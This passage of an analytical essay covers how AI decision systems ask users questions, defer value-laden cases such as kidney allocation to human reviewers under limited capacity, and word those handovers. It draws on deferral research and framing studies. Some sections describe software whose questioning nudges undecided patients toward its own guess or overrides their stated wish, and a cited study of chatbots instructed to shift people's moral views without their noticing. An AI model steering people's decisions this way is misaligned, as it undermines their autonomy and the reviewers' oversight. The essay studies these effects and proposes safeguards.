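Repeating the question helps little when the patient is torn. If each reply independently matches the patient's considered choice 65% of the time, the majority of three replies matches it 72% of the time. Sending three messages subtracts 3 from the payoff, which leaves an expected payoff of about 1.4, compared with 2 from asking once. A different question may do better, such as whether the patient would still accept the kidney if the wait for a better one were only three months. Answering it might help the patient work out what matters to them, but the patient would then be making the decision, with the software only helping.

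The system also has to find out whether a person is torn. It could let the patient answer "I'm not sure", or ask again a few days later and compare the replies. A kidney offer expires too quickly for the second method, so the hospital would need to ask patients about imperfect kidneys before an offer arrives.

Asking questions can sometimes show that an apparent conflict between people's interests isn't real. Patient B might prefer to wait for a closer match, in which case the kidney can go to Patient A. If both want it, even complete knowledge of their wishes may not settle who should get it. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the agent would ask which objective to pursue, for example whether years of life should count for more than dependents. Whoever answers that question in effect chooses between the patients, so the system must ask someone entitled to make that choice, and not simply the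 nurse using the software.

A person can give a reliable answer without having the authority to decide. The parents who expect their daughter to give her brother a kidney could state their wishes without hesitation, and a calculation that treated those wishes as the target would assign a high value to asking them, but the choice belongs to the daughter. Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't help either, since a person's certainty has no bearing on their right to decide. The system should find out who has that right and hand the decision to them.

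The same is true of Li and colleagues' impossible requests. If a hospital's rules exclude every patient who could receive a kidney in time, the system can identify the smallest change that would solve the problem, but only the body responsible for the rules can approve it.

### How questions can steer a decision

A series of harmless questions can push a torn person towards the system's first guess. Suppose that the penalty for messaging the patient is now only 0.5. The software still assigns a 60% probability to the patient wanting to accept, and it treats each reply as 90% reliable. If the patient says "accept", a second reply could not change the decision, so the software accepts. If the patient says "wait", a second reply is worth about 0.86, which is more than the penalty, so the software asks again. A second "wait" ends the questions, but a change to "accept" returns the probability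 to 60%, and the software starts over.

A patient who is evenly torn, and gives each reply half the time, will end up accepting the kidney two times in three, even though nobody has tried to persuade them. This happens because the software guesses that the patient will accept and double-checks only the replies that go against its guess. The method is efficient when the patient has a clear preference. The developer can remove the bias for torn patients by fixing an odd number of questions in advance and following the majority of the replies.

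The choice of questions and the wording of the options can have a similar effect. A system that asks the patient about time on dialysis, but never about the risk of a second operation, may reach a decision the patient would reject even if the patient answers every question sincerely. A coordinator who takes over the decision can notice the missing topic and raise it, but a patient who only answers questions may not know what the software left out.

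The system also controls how it uses the reply. If it initially assigns a 95% probability to the patient wanting to accept the kidney, and the patient says "wait", that probability falls only to 68%. The calculation then favours accepting the kidney against the patient's stated wish. Under a strict value-of-information rule, the system would not have asked, because no reply could change its action. But a hospital may require the question anyway, and the patient would reasonably assume that the answer could affect the decision.

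The calculation goes wrong here because it treats the reply as evidence about what the patient wants. When the decision belongs to the patient, a considered reply should settle it, even if the software predicted something else. The developer can make the patient's answer binding, so that asking the question in effect hands over the decision.

Answering questions also takes time and can require users to disclose private information, such as medical symptoms. Dong and colleagues say that users should be able to decline a question or tell the agent to proceed without an answer. People who are asked too many questions may also stop reading them carefully, which would lower the reliability of their answers, on which the calculation depends.

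### What developers tell their models about asking

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave and which Anthropic uses in training them, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". They also want Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives, even when it disagrees. They warn that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, which counts against asking merely out of caution.

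OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend. The revision also adds defaults on supporting people's ability to choose for themselves.

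The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told the model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In an earlier version, which the commentator Mowshowitz outlines in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the advice to state assumptions and ask questions was a guideline, the level of instruction that is easiest to override. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the new version with the old and describes them as "philosophically and practically similar", so OpenAI's general approach to asking has probably not changed much.

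Anthropic's rule for when a model should ask a question depends on whether the request is genuinely ambiguous, while OpenAI's 2025 rule depends on whether different assumptions would lead the model to act differently. OpenAI's rule is closer to the value of information. An ambiguous request can still need no question, as when the same apartment is best under every reading. The difference may be small in practice, since a model could take "genuine" ambiguity to mean ambiguity that affects what it should do.

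OpenAI's new emphasis on memory could spare users many questions about settled preferences. Relying on memory is risky for value judgments, because a patient who said last spring that they would take any kidney may have changed their mind. A remembered answer to a hard moral question is weaker evidence of what someone wants now than a remembered milk preference, so the model should be more willing to ask again.

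Both rules mainly address cases where a user's wishes are unclear. Anthropic's principle of respecting users' decisions about their own lives would cover a patient choosing whether to accept an imperfect kidney, but not a choice between two patients. The 2025 Model Spec made inaction the default when two of its most fundamental principles conflict, but inaction is not a safe fallback when a kidney offer is about to expire.

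## Dividing a fixed amount of human review

The handover rules so far assume that a person is free to take each case. Suppose a hospital's reviewers can decide 50 cases a day and a fixed confidence threshold sends them 80. The backlog grows by 30 cases a day. After ten days, 300 cases are waiting, and a new case at the back of the queue waits six days, far longer than a kidney offer stays open.

Moving the threshold so that it sends reviewers 50 cases a day on average does not solve the problem, because the threshold does not adjust to the number of cases arriving or reviewers working. If reviewers who can handle 50 cases a day receive 80 on each of five busy days and 20 on each of the next five, the backlog climbs to 150, a three-day wait, before they catch up. If the quiet days come first, the reviewers have time for 30 more cases a day while the machine decides cases they could have taken.

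### Ranking cases by what review would achieve

When time is short, a reviewer's minute should go where it prevents the most harm. If e_m, e_h and S have the same meaning as in the handover rule and a review takes t minutes, the loss that review avoids per minute is

(e_m − e_h) × S / t.

This can give a very different order from ranking by the machine's uncertainty. The invented cases below are listed by that uncertainty, from highest to lowest.

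| Case | Machine errs | Human errs | Loss from an error | Minutes | Loss avoided | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients, one kidney, public split 60/40 | 40% | 48% | 100 | 20 | −8 | −0.4 |
| Should a missed appointment count against a patient? | 35% | 15% | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Patient torn about an imperfect kidney | 30% | 10% | 50 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Family wants bad news withheld | 20% | 5% | 100 | 30 | 15 | 0.5 |
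| Donor under family pressure | 10% | 2% | 500 | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |

Suppose the reviewers have 30 minutes. If they review the most uncertain cases first, they take the kidney case and the missed appointment and don't have time for the next one. They avoid a loss of 2 but add a loss of 8, which leaves the hospital 6 worse off than with no review. If they rank cases by loss avoided per minute, they take the donor and the torn patient and avoid a loss of 50.

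Dividing the gain from review by the time it takes also matters. Reviewing the family's request avoids a larger loss than reviewing the torn patient's case (15 against 10), but it takes half an hour, in which a reviewer could handle three cases like the torn patient's and avoid a loss of 30.

In the example, the ranking sends a case to a reviewer only if review would avoid a loss of more than 0.5 per minute. This threshold replaces the fixed handover cost in the earlier rule, and it rises on busy days and falls on quiet ones. When a few long cases fill the day, a different combination of cases may use the time slightly better, but the ranking is close to the best possible when each case is short compared with the time available.

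### Deciding which posts join the queue

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a system that has to apply such a price without knowing how many cases will come. Their setting is a social media platform that receives at most one post per period. The system sees the post's type, such as text or video, but not how harmful the post is. It then makes three decisions:

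1. It classifies the post, leaving it up or removing it at once.
2. It either admits the post to the review queue or lets the classification stand.
3. At the end of the period, it picks one waiting post for the reviewers. Whether they finish it in that period depends on how many of them are on duty and how long posts of that type take.

When reviewers finish reviewing a post, they learn its true harm and reverse the machine's decision if it was wrong. Until then, a wrong decision does damage in every period in which people would still view the post. Lykouris and Weng call the number of those periods the post's lifetime.

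Write r for the average loss per period when the machine makes the better of its two choices for that type, and ℓ for the lifetime. A post that nobody reviews then loses r × ℓ on average. Admitting it avoids most of that loss but makes other posts wait, and mistakes about those posts last longer. The rule, called BACID, admits a post if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q,

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β is 1/√(Kℓ_max), with K the number of types and ℓ_max the longest lifetime. If there is one type, r is 0.5 and posts last 400 periods, β is 1/20 and the left side is 10, so the system admits posts as long as no more than 10 are waiting. If posts last 1,600 periods, it admits them as long as no more than 20 are. The reviewers then take the oldest post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

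The quantity r also shows that sending only borderline posts to people can miss posts where review would avoid more loss. Suppose posts of one type have a harm of +1 or −1 with equal probability, where a negative number means that the post does good. Their average harm is zero, so they are borderline, and the expected loss is 0.5 per period whether the machine keeps or removes them. Posts of another type have a harm of +10 in 80% of cases and −10 in the rest. Their average harm is +6, so the machine removes them all, including the 20% that do good. This gives an expected loss of 2 per period, so reviewing these posts avoids four times as much loss as reviewing the borderline ones.

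Lykouris and Weng measure regret as the average loss per period beyond that of an idealised policy with the same reviewers but no review delays. In their example, one post arrives every period and the reviewers finish one every two periods on average. Regret is at least rℓ/2 if the machine decides everything, and at least rℓ/6 if every post goes to people, because the queue grows until reviews come too late to matter. Both figures grow in proportion to the lifetime, whereas BACID's regret grows at most with the square root of the longest lifetime. Lykouris and Weng prove that no deterministic rule can improve on that rate in general. If posts lasted 100 times as long, the limit on BACID's regret would grow about tenfold and the other two figures a hundredfold.

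They also simulated a platform with nine reviewers for four fifths of the time and two for the rest. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. One rival policy, which adjusted to the arrival rate and the number of reviewers on duty but ignored the current queue, did much worse.

The proofs assume that reviewers are always right, and Lykouris and Weng list fallible reviewers as an open problem. Under that assumption, review in the 60/40 kidney case would appear to save 40 when it actually loses 8, so the system would use scarce review time to make its record worse.

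### Reviews that pay off later

BACID assumes that the typical harm of each type of post is known in advance. A system without this information can estimate it only from the posts people review, and may never estimate it accurately.

Lykouris and Weng simulate a platform on which half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. Text posts last ten times as long, so reviewing one avoids more loss. When the system has little data on a type of post, it uses an optimistic estimate of how much review might help. This usually makes a learning system try everything. Here, the queue of text posts was always longer than the queue of videos, so the reviewers never got to a video in 100,000 periods, although videos made up 40% of the posts after the first 5,000. With no reviewed videos, the system estimated their average harm at zero and left them all up.

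Reviewing one video would have helped little with that video but a great deal with all the later ones. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue with room for a single post. A post enters this queue if the system cannot yet determine whether posts of that type are harmful on average, and reviewers take it before any other post. The number of these extra reviews grows only with the logarithm of time, so they soon become a negligible share of the reviewers' work.

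Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, found a related problem for language models that pass questions to experts. The model answers each question 20 times, and its confidence is the share of those answers that agree. If the first few answers that experts check at some confidence level happen to be right, a system that relies on average accuracy will accept every later answer at that level, and it gets no feedback on the answers it accepts. Their method instead uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so it keeps consulting the experts until it has enough evidence.

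On a set of medical exam questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its answers agreed, and below full agreement its agreement score was almost useless for predicting accuracy. A system that treated the score as accurate had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. Agreement would probably be an even less reliable guide in the kidney cases, where language models seldom show indecision.

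Saketos and colleagues also calculate how congestion should change the threshold. The system defers only if the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the expected loss from deferring, including the delay to later cases. In their tests, an error adds a loss of 1, a deferral adds 0.25, and each waiting question adds 0.03 per round, while the experts finish a question in about one round in three. Without congestion, the system should defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. Congestion lowers this threshold to at most about 69%, even when no questions are waiting, and lowers it further as the queue grows.

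### Sharing cases among judges of different skill

The hospital also has to decide which reviewer gets which case. L2D usually picks the best reviewer for each case as if that reviewer had unlimited time. Taking the cases in turn and giving each to the best reviewer who still has room respects the time limits, but it can use up the best reviewer's time on cases that others could have handled.

Suppose a senior ethicist and a junior colleague can each take one more case today. On the first case to arrive, the senior would match the hospital's standard 90% of the time and the junior 88%. On the second, the senior would match it 90% of the time and the junior 60%. If each case goes to the better available reviewer as it arrives, the senior takes the first and the junior the second, for 1.5 expected matches. The reverse assignment gives 1.78. The senior's time is most useful on cases the junior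 would handle badly, even if the senior does better on other cases.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, avoid this by assigning a whole batch at once. One model estimates the machine's chance of being right on each case, and another estimates each person's. A solver then searches for the assignment with the best total that respects each person's daily limit. Only this last step uses the limits, so a manager can change them when somebody is ill without retraining either model. The model that estimates people's accuracy can be trained on ordinary records in which only one person judged each case.

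The test used applications for bank accounts, some of them fraudulent, and nine simulated analysts. In the main setting, accepting a fraudulent application counted about 17 times as much as rejecting an honest one, and the method gave worse mistakes more weight in training. Across six combinations of error weights and caseloads, it reduced total weighted error by 8.4% on average. Some of that gain may come from modelling the analysts together rather than from assigning cases in batches, since the rival L2D method did neither. In one of the six settings, the method did no better than assigning cases at random.

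A decision on a kidney offer can't wait for a batch of cases to build up. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best policy can assign cases one at a time if each judge has a penalty. The system subtracts the penalty from the judge's chance of being right and picks the judge with the highest result. With a penalty of 0.1 for the senior ethicist, the first case goes to the junior (0.88 against 0.80 after the subtraction) and the second to the senior (0.80 against 0.60). If one judge is better on every case, that judge gets the cases where their lead is largest.

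Nobody knows in advance how much to subtract from each judge's score, so Wu and colleagues use a running tally. If a judge's share is 10% of cases, the tally rises by 0.9 with each case the judge gets and falls by 0.1 with each case that goes elsewhere, though never below zero. The system subtracts half the tally from the judge's score, so one case lowers the score by 0.45, and the effect wears off over the next nine cases if they go elsewhere. At the same time, the system learns each judge's strengths from whether their answers turn out right. In tests with classifiers, language models and human labels for images, it made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares.

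Because the fixed shares kept sending cases to every judge, the system had the side benefit of continuing to learn about all of them, and adding deliberate experiments helped little further. On value questions, though, the hospital would have to pay for each comparison with its chosen standard.

### When the work grows faster than the staff

All these methods divide a given amount of review. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) asks how long any such amount will be enough. Reviewers can keep up only if the workload, the number of cases multiplied by the time per case, stays within the hours available. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while the staff grows by a fixed number of people, it eventually exceeds those hours. At 30% growth a year, doubling an otherwise constant staff postpones that point by 2.6 years, and cutting the workload once by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years.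 Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before that point.

Naito therefore proposes to cap the total review time that new submissions may take up. Each submission's share would depend on features that a program can count, so a patent application with fifty claims and 120 pages would use up much more of the allowance than one with three claims and ten pages. Naito leaves content out of the count because a machine that judged it could make the mistakes that review is meant to catch, and a person who judged it would use up the time the cap is meant to save. Ranking by avoidable loss has the first of these problems, since the machine has to estimate its own errors.

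The argument is theoretical and the growth rates are assumptions. In Naito's simulations, the design gained a median of three years over adding staff alone, and in most runs it lost that advantage if its effect wore off within about six years. The argument also applies only where anyone can submit, as with a public chatbot that passes moral questions to people. A transplant unit has a limited number of patients and may be able to hire fast enough.

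### What the ranking does to moral questions

The kidney case comes last in the list of five because a model that accurately predicts the split among judges outscores a randomly chosen judge. A hospital that ranks cases by avoidable loss would therefore never send such a case to a person.

The hospital can add a benefit for accountability, though its size is a matter of judgment. If that benefit is worth 50 points in the kidney case, review gains 42 points in 20 minutes, or 2.1 per minute, and the case moves from last place to first. If it is worth 40 points, the kidney case comes second, behind the donor case.

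The other stakes are just as open to dispute. If withholding bad news from a patient is five times as serious a wrong as the table assumes, that case scores 2.5 per minute and ranks above the donor case. A fraud team can measure its errors in money, but there is no common unit for the wrongs of deceiving a patient and pressuring a donor. A committee can reduce the problem by first dividing the hours among kinds of question and then ranking cases only within each kind, where the stakes are easier to compare. If it gives a third of the time to questions about consent, it is still weighing them against other kinds of question, but it does so openly and can defend its choice.

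The budget for human review also determines how many contested questions machines decide. Suppose 200 contested cases arrive each day and people can review 50. The machine decides the other 150, or 75%. If use doubles and staffing stays the same, it decides 350 of 400, or 87.5%. A hiring freeze can therefore increase the machine's share without anyone arguing that machines should make more moral decisions, and the people who approved the deferral policy may never be asked to consider the change.

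A threshold that falls as the queue grows has the same effect within a single week. A case that would go to a human reviewer on a quiet Tuesday may go to the machine on a busy Friday. The hospital should at least record the threshold used for each decision, so that someone can see how far it moved.

People from small groups face a further disadvantage. Suppose the machine errs on 30% of cases that involve patients who need an interpreter, but the system estimates 5%. A reviewer would err on 4%, an error loses 100, and a review takes ten minutes. Review would avoid a loss of 2.6 per minute, more than for any case in the table, but the system calculates 0.1. The cases therefore stay at the bottom, nobody reviews them, and the estimate never improves. The same thing happened to Lykouris and Weng's videos, even though they weren't rare. Dividing by time adds to the disadvantage, because a conversation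 through an interpreter takes longer. If it takes twice as long, the case's priority halves, although the case is just as important.

BACID has a similar effect. It readily admits a post of a rare type because few posts of that type are waiting, but reviewers work on the type with the longest queue. If reviews take equally long, they reach the rare type only when its queue has grown as long as the others, and its first posts may have expired by then.

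### Quotas, audits and cases that time out

The hospital could reserve 5 of its 50 daily review places for patients who need an interpreter. If, as the system estimates, reviewing each displaced case would have avoided a loss of 10 points and reviewing each reserved case avoids a loss of 1, the quota loses 45 points a day. If reviewing each reserved case actually avoids a loss of 26, the quota gains 80 points a day. The hospital cannot know which is true until it has reviewed some of the reserved cases, which is a reason to start with a quota and adjust it later.

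A quota also requires the hospital to record who belongs to the group, which some patients may not want, and the reserved places can go unused. Lykouris and Weng raise this problem of unused places against setting aside a fixed part of the staff for labelling. They instead use a queue with a single place, which takes up a reviewer's time only while the system still has something to learn. The hospital could release unfilled places at noon. But it should not end a fairness quota just because the machine's estimates have become good, though it could end a quota meant for learning at that point.

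Random audits can find mistakes that nobody suspected. Reviewers take a random sample of the cases the machine decided and judge them without seeing its answers. Five audits a day give 100 in a month of twenty working days. If the reviewers disagree with the machine on 10 of them, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 5% and 18%. The audits take up a tenth of the reviewers' places, mostly with easy cases. If patients who need an interpreter make up 1% of the total, the month's sample contains about one. Collecting 100 such cases would take about eight years, so the hospital should sample small groups more heavily.

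Assigning some cases at random also helps in judging the reviewers. Alves and colleagues point out that a deferral system may send its hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, whose record then looks worse than a colleague's. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some random cases, which would also provide fresh training data as the analysts change.

Some cases will still run out of time. If each case in the opening example had to be decided within three days, the backlog would reach 150 after five days, and the wait would reach the deadline. From then on, about 30 of each day's 80 cases would expire, and the 50 that people did decide would each have waited nearly three days. If the system instead admitted only 50 a day and settled the rest at once, the reviewers would decide just as many cases, and nobody would wait more than about a day. Many time-outs are therefore a sign that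 the system admits too many cases.

The simplest default for cases that expire is the machine's own answer. In Saketos and colleagues' model, that answer stands whenever the queue is full, and in Lykouris and Weng's, the machine's classification applies for as long as a post waits. On a value question, this default means the machine decides the cases it was supposed to leave to people. The hospital should count them as machine decisions when it reports its coverage.

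A better default is one that someone can reverse. For the donor under family pressure, that would be "not yet", with a new date for review, though the brother would spend longer on dialysis. If an expired case counted as consent instead, relatives who wanted the donation would have a reason to delay the review.

A kidney offer that is about to expire has no such default, so the hospital needs a person on call. Two such cases, at twenty minutes each, would take up only 8% of an eight-hour shift. The reviewer can work through the ordinary queue the rest of the time, as long as those cases can be interrupted.

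## Wording the question that goes to a human

The methods for ranking and assigning cases treat a reviewer's chance of error as fixed, but it depends partly on the message sent with the case. Developers usually evaluate selective prediction using answers from people who worked without AI, and assume that people would answer the same way when an AI hands them a case. Two experiments tested that assumption on factual questions.

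### Telling people that the machine has deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 people wildlife-camera photographs from the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images on which a model had deferred. A quarter of the images came with no message, a quarter with the model's prediction, a quarter with a note that the model had deferred, and a quarter with both. The researchers chose the images so that the model's prediction was right for half of them.

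People were most accurate, at 61.9%, when they knew the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. With no message, they scored 58.4%. Across all conditions, mentioning the deferral raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, while showing the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Bondi and colleagues suspect that mentioning the deferral made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, though they did not test this.

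Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the model on the images it got right, so a correct prediction could help only a little. On the images it got wrong, their accuracy was close to chance without the prediction and fell to 41.9% with it. People followed the prediction most often when they were least sure of their own answer.

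If those two effects held at other accuracy levels, showing the prediction would help only when the model was right on more than about 63% of the cases it deferred. It was right on 57.7% of the full set of deferred images, so showing its predictions would have lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would hold for other data, other uses or more expert people.

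*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied 259 hospital clinicians making treatment decisions for hypothetical patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause it, alone or together, so each patient required three treatment decisions. The clinicians judged three cases unaided and then six with an AI model. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of predictions the researchers knew to be unreliable, about 89% of which were wrong. The table covers only decisions where the model's prediction was unreliable.

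| | Correct decisions | Absent conditions treated | Present conditions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Bad predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered 5 of those points. The remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant, but clinicians missed significantly more conditions when the model deferred than when they worked alone, leaving 42 rather than 31 of every 100 conditions that needed treatment untreated.

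These clinicians had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not show whether the model had predicted the condition. Jabbour and colleagues think some still read it as the absence of a diagnosis. The predictions still on the screen may also have come to mind more easily. If the model rates pneumonia as likely and defers on heart failure, pneumonia already seems to explain the patient's shortness of breath. Missed conditions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

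A reviewer could make the same mistake on a value question. Suppose a system checks a living donor's file, reports no concern about payment or mental capacity, and defers on family pressure. The reviewer may conclude that the system found no sign of pressure either. It would be safer to ask about family pressure in a question that the reviewer must answer before closing the file. But the question could also mislead the reviewer by suggesting that somebody suspects pressure.

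### How wording moves moral judgments

Value questions have no answer key to reveal such errors, but psychologists can word the same choice in two ways and compare people's answers. In a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72% of people chose the certain option. When the same option read "400 people will die", 22% chose it.

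Most wording effects are smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Moral judgments differed between gain and loss wordings by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for weak results that probably went unpublished. On an evenly divided question, a difference of 0.50 corresponds to about 60% choosing an option in one wording and 40% in the other, and a difference of 0.22 to about 55% and 45%.

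The philosopher Joshua May argues that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and argue that framing would be a problem even if he were right. Small effects matter more when a system defers to people, because the cases it hands over are often close. A panel does not average the effect away, because all its members read the same text. If the wording moves each member's chance of accepting from 45% to 55%, it moves the chance that a majority of a panel of three accepts from 42.5% to 57.5%.

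Expertise seems to offer little protection against the effects of wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the wording gave the number of deaths and 32% when it gave the number of people saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the others. Making half the participants wait 15 seconds and consider other ways of describing the case did not shrink the gap.

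The order of the cases mattered too. On a seven-point scale of moral badness, participants rated diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one at 3.2 if they saw that case first, and at 4.2 if they had just judged a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or a stable opinion about them, showed order effects at least as large as the rest did.

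One objection is that the two wordings may not carry the same information. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem people saw. Instead, answers to the second problem shifted towards those that the opposite wording usually produces. They leave open that some other reading could make the answers rational.

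*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors* found that changing the description of the ground rules a robot followed had no reliable effect on people's moral ratings of its behaviour. A hospital therefore cannot assume how much its own wording will affect judgments and has to test it.

People also rate harm through inaction as less wrong and less blameworthy than harm through action. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise (0.14 to 0.77), and the effect was weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame. A hospital therefore has reason to be careful with defaults. If a donation goes ahead unless the reviewer objects, an unsure reviewer can let it proceed and feel less responsible for the result.

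### One question in three wordings

A system might defer on the case of the woman whose parents expect her to give her brother a kidney. It could then word the question for a reviewer in any of these ways.

| Wording | Question |
|---|---|
| As a rule violation | "Hospital policy forbids accepting a kidney from a donor under pressure. This donor's parents told her that they expect her to donate. Should we make an exception?" |
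| As a harm avoided | "A man on dialysis could come off it next month with his sister's kidney. Should we spare him the wait?" |
| As a neutral description | "A woman has offered her brother a kidney. Their parents had told her that they expect her to. She says that she wants to donate. Her brother is on dialysis. Should we accept the offer or decline it?" |

The rule wording encourages refusal. "Make an exception" presupposes that the parents' remark amounts to pressure, which is the point in doubt, and a reviewer who wants to accept has to justify breaking a policy. But if the hospital has such a policy, the reviewer needs to know about it.

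The harm wording encourages acceptance. It mentions the sister only as the source of a kidney, and it makes refusing seem to mean leaving a sick man to suffer. A reviewer could approve the operation without learning that the parents had said anything. However, the harm wording does convey what delay would mean for the brother, which the neutral version reduces to five words.

The neutral wording prompts the reviewer to weigh the sister's position against the brother's. It isn't perfectly neutral, because someone chose those four facts and put the dialysis last. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* reports an experiment that varied whether people read about a person's intention or the outcome first, and it found that information presented later can weigh more. The question also leaves out a third possibility, talking to the woman alone before deciding.

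*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that talk of rules and talk of consequences shift people's moral views in different directions. In the first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they leaned towards the best overall outcome. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. A single sentence in a case file would presumably have a much smaller effect than 20 conversations.

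A hospital could reduce these influences with the following procedure:

1. State the facts before the options.
2. Describe the options in parallel terms.
3. Show the machine's leaning only after the reviewer has given a first answer.
4. Vary the order of facts, options and cases.
5. Ask a sample of the questions again in reversed wording and measure how often the answer flips.

Each of these has a price.

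### Facts first, then parallel options

Putting facts first may reduce the effect of a question's wording, but the evidence is thin. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students could open cards for more information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. There was a 19-point gap between gain and loss wording when students opened at most one card, and no clear gap when they opened more. But the students chose how many cards to open, and the more careful ones may already have been less easily influenced. Reading more facts also takes more of the reviewer's time.

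A language model is the obvious candidate to write down the facts, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In that study, essays on whether money leads to happiness were 69% more likely to take no side when people relied heavily on a language model than when they wrote without one. A model that summarises an interview with the donor could turn "I don't feel I can say no" into "she has discussed the decision with her family". The hospital can attach the donor's own words to the summary, though this makes the file longer.

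To write parallel options, the person wording the question states who gains, who loses, and when for each one. *Moral judgment reloaded*, which presents a set of dilemmas for research, shows how to do this for single words. It leaves "kill" and "save" out of the final question because "kill" inclines people towards inaction and "save" towards action. Instead, it asks about throwing an injured person overboard to keep everyone else in the air. Similarly, the hospital could ask the reviewer to choose between "accept" and "decline", with neither selected in advance.

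Parallel wording can mislead, though, by hiding a real difference between the options, for example when declining is lawful and accepting is not. Words like "coerced" also convey moral information, and leaving them out may omit the most important finding. For people who think doing harm is worse than allowing it, the influence of a default isn't a bias. The hospital should therefore tell the reviewer what will happen if nobody decides, in a separate sentence from the options.

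### Holding back the machine's leaning

A machine's verdict can strongly influence a person's moral judgment. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave people advice from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor", then asked them whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. The analysis covers 1,269 people. When ChatGPT argued in favour, 70% said it was right to push the stranger, compared with 27% when it argued against. When ChatGPT gave only its verdict, the figures were 77% and 23%. Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma.

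That would be a serious problem for handover, since a reviewer who takes the way out hands the decision back to the machine. If the result holds, leaving out the machine's reasons would not be enough to prevent this. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, however, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) found that reasons matter. Their participants heard recorded verdicts that contradicted common moral opinion, and believed these came from an AI. When the recording included a sentence or two of justification, people followed the verdicts about as often as they followed a unanimous human group. They did so clearly less often when it gave no justification. Reasons may matter more when a verdict seems odd.

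Reviewers who give their own answer first can still be swayed by what a model says afterward. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. People found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they apparently did not notice its influence.

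The first answer does give the hospital a record of what each reviewer thought before seeing the machine's leaning. Suppose 100 reviewers first disagree with the machine, and 30 of them switch after seeing its leaning. If they had seen it from the start, the hospital would probably have counted about 30 more verdicts as independent agreement with the machine. With both answers on file, it can ask those 30 reviewers what changed their minds.

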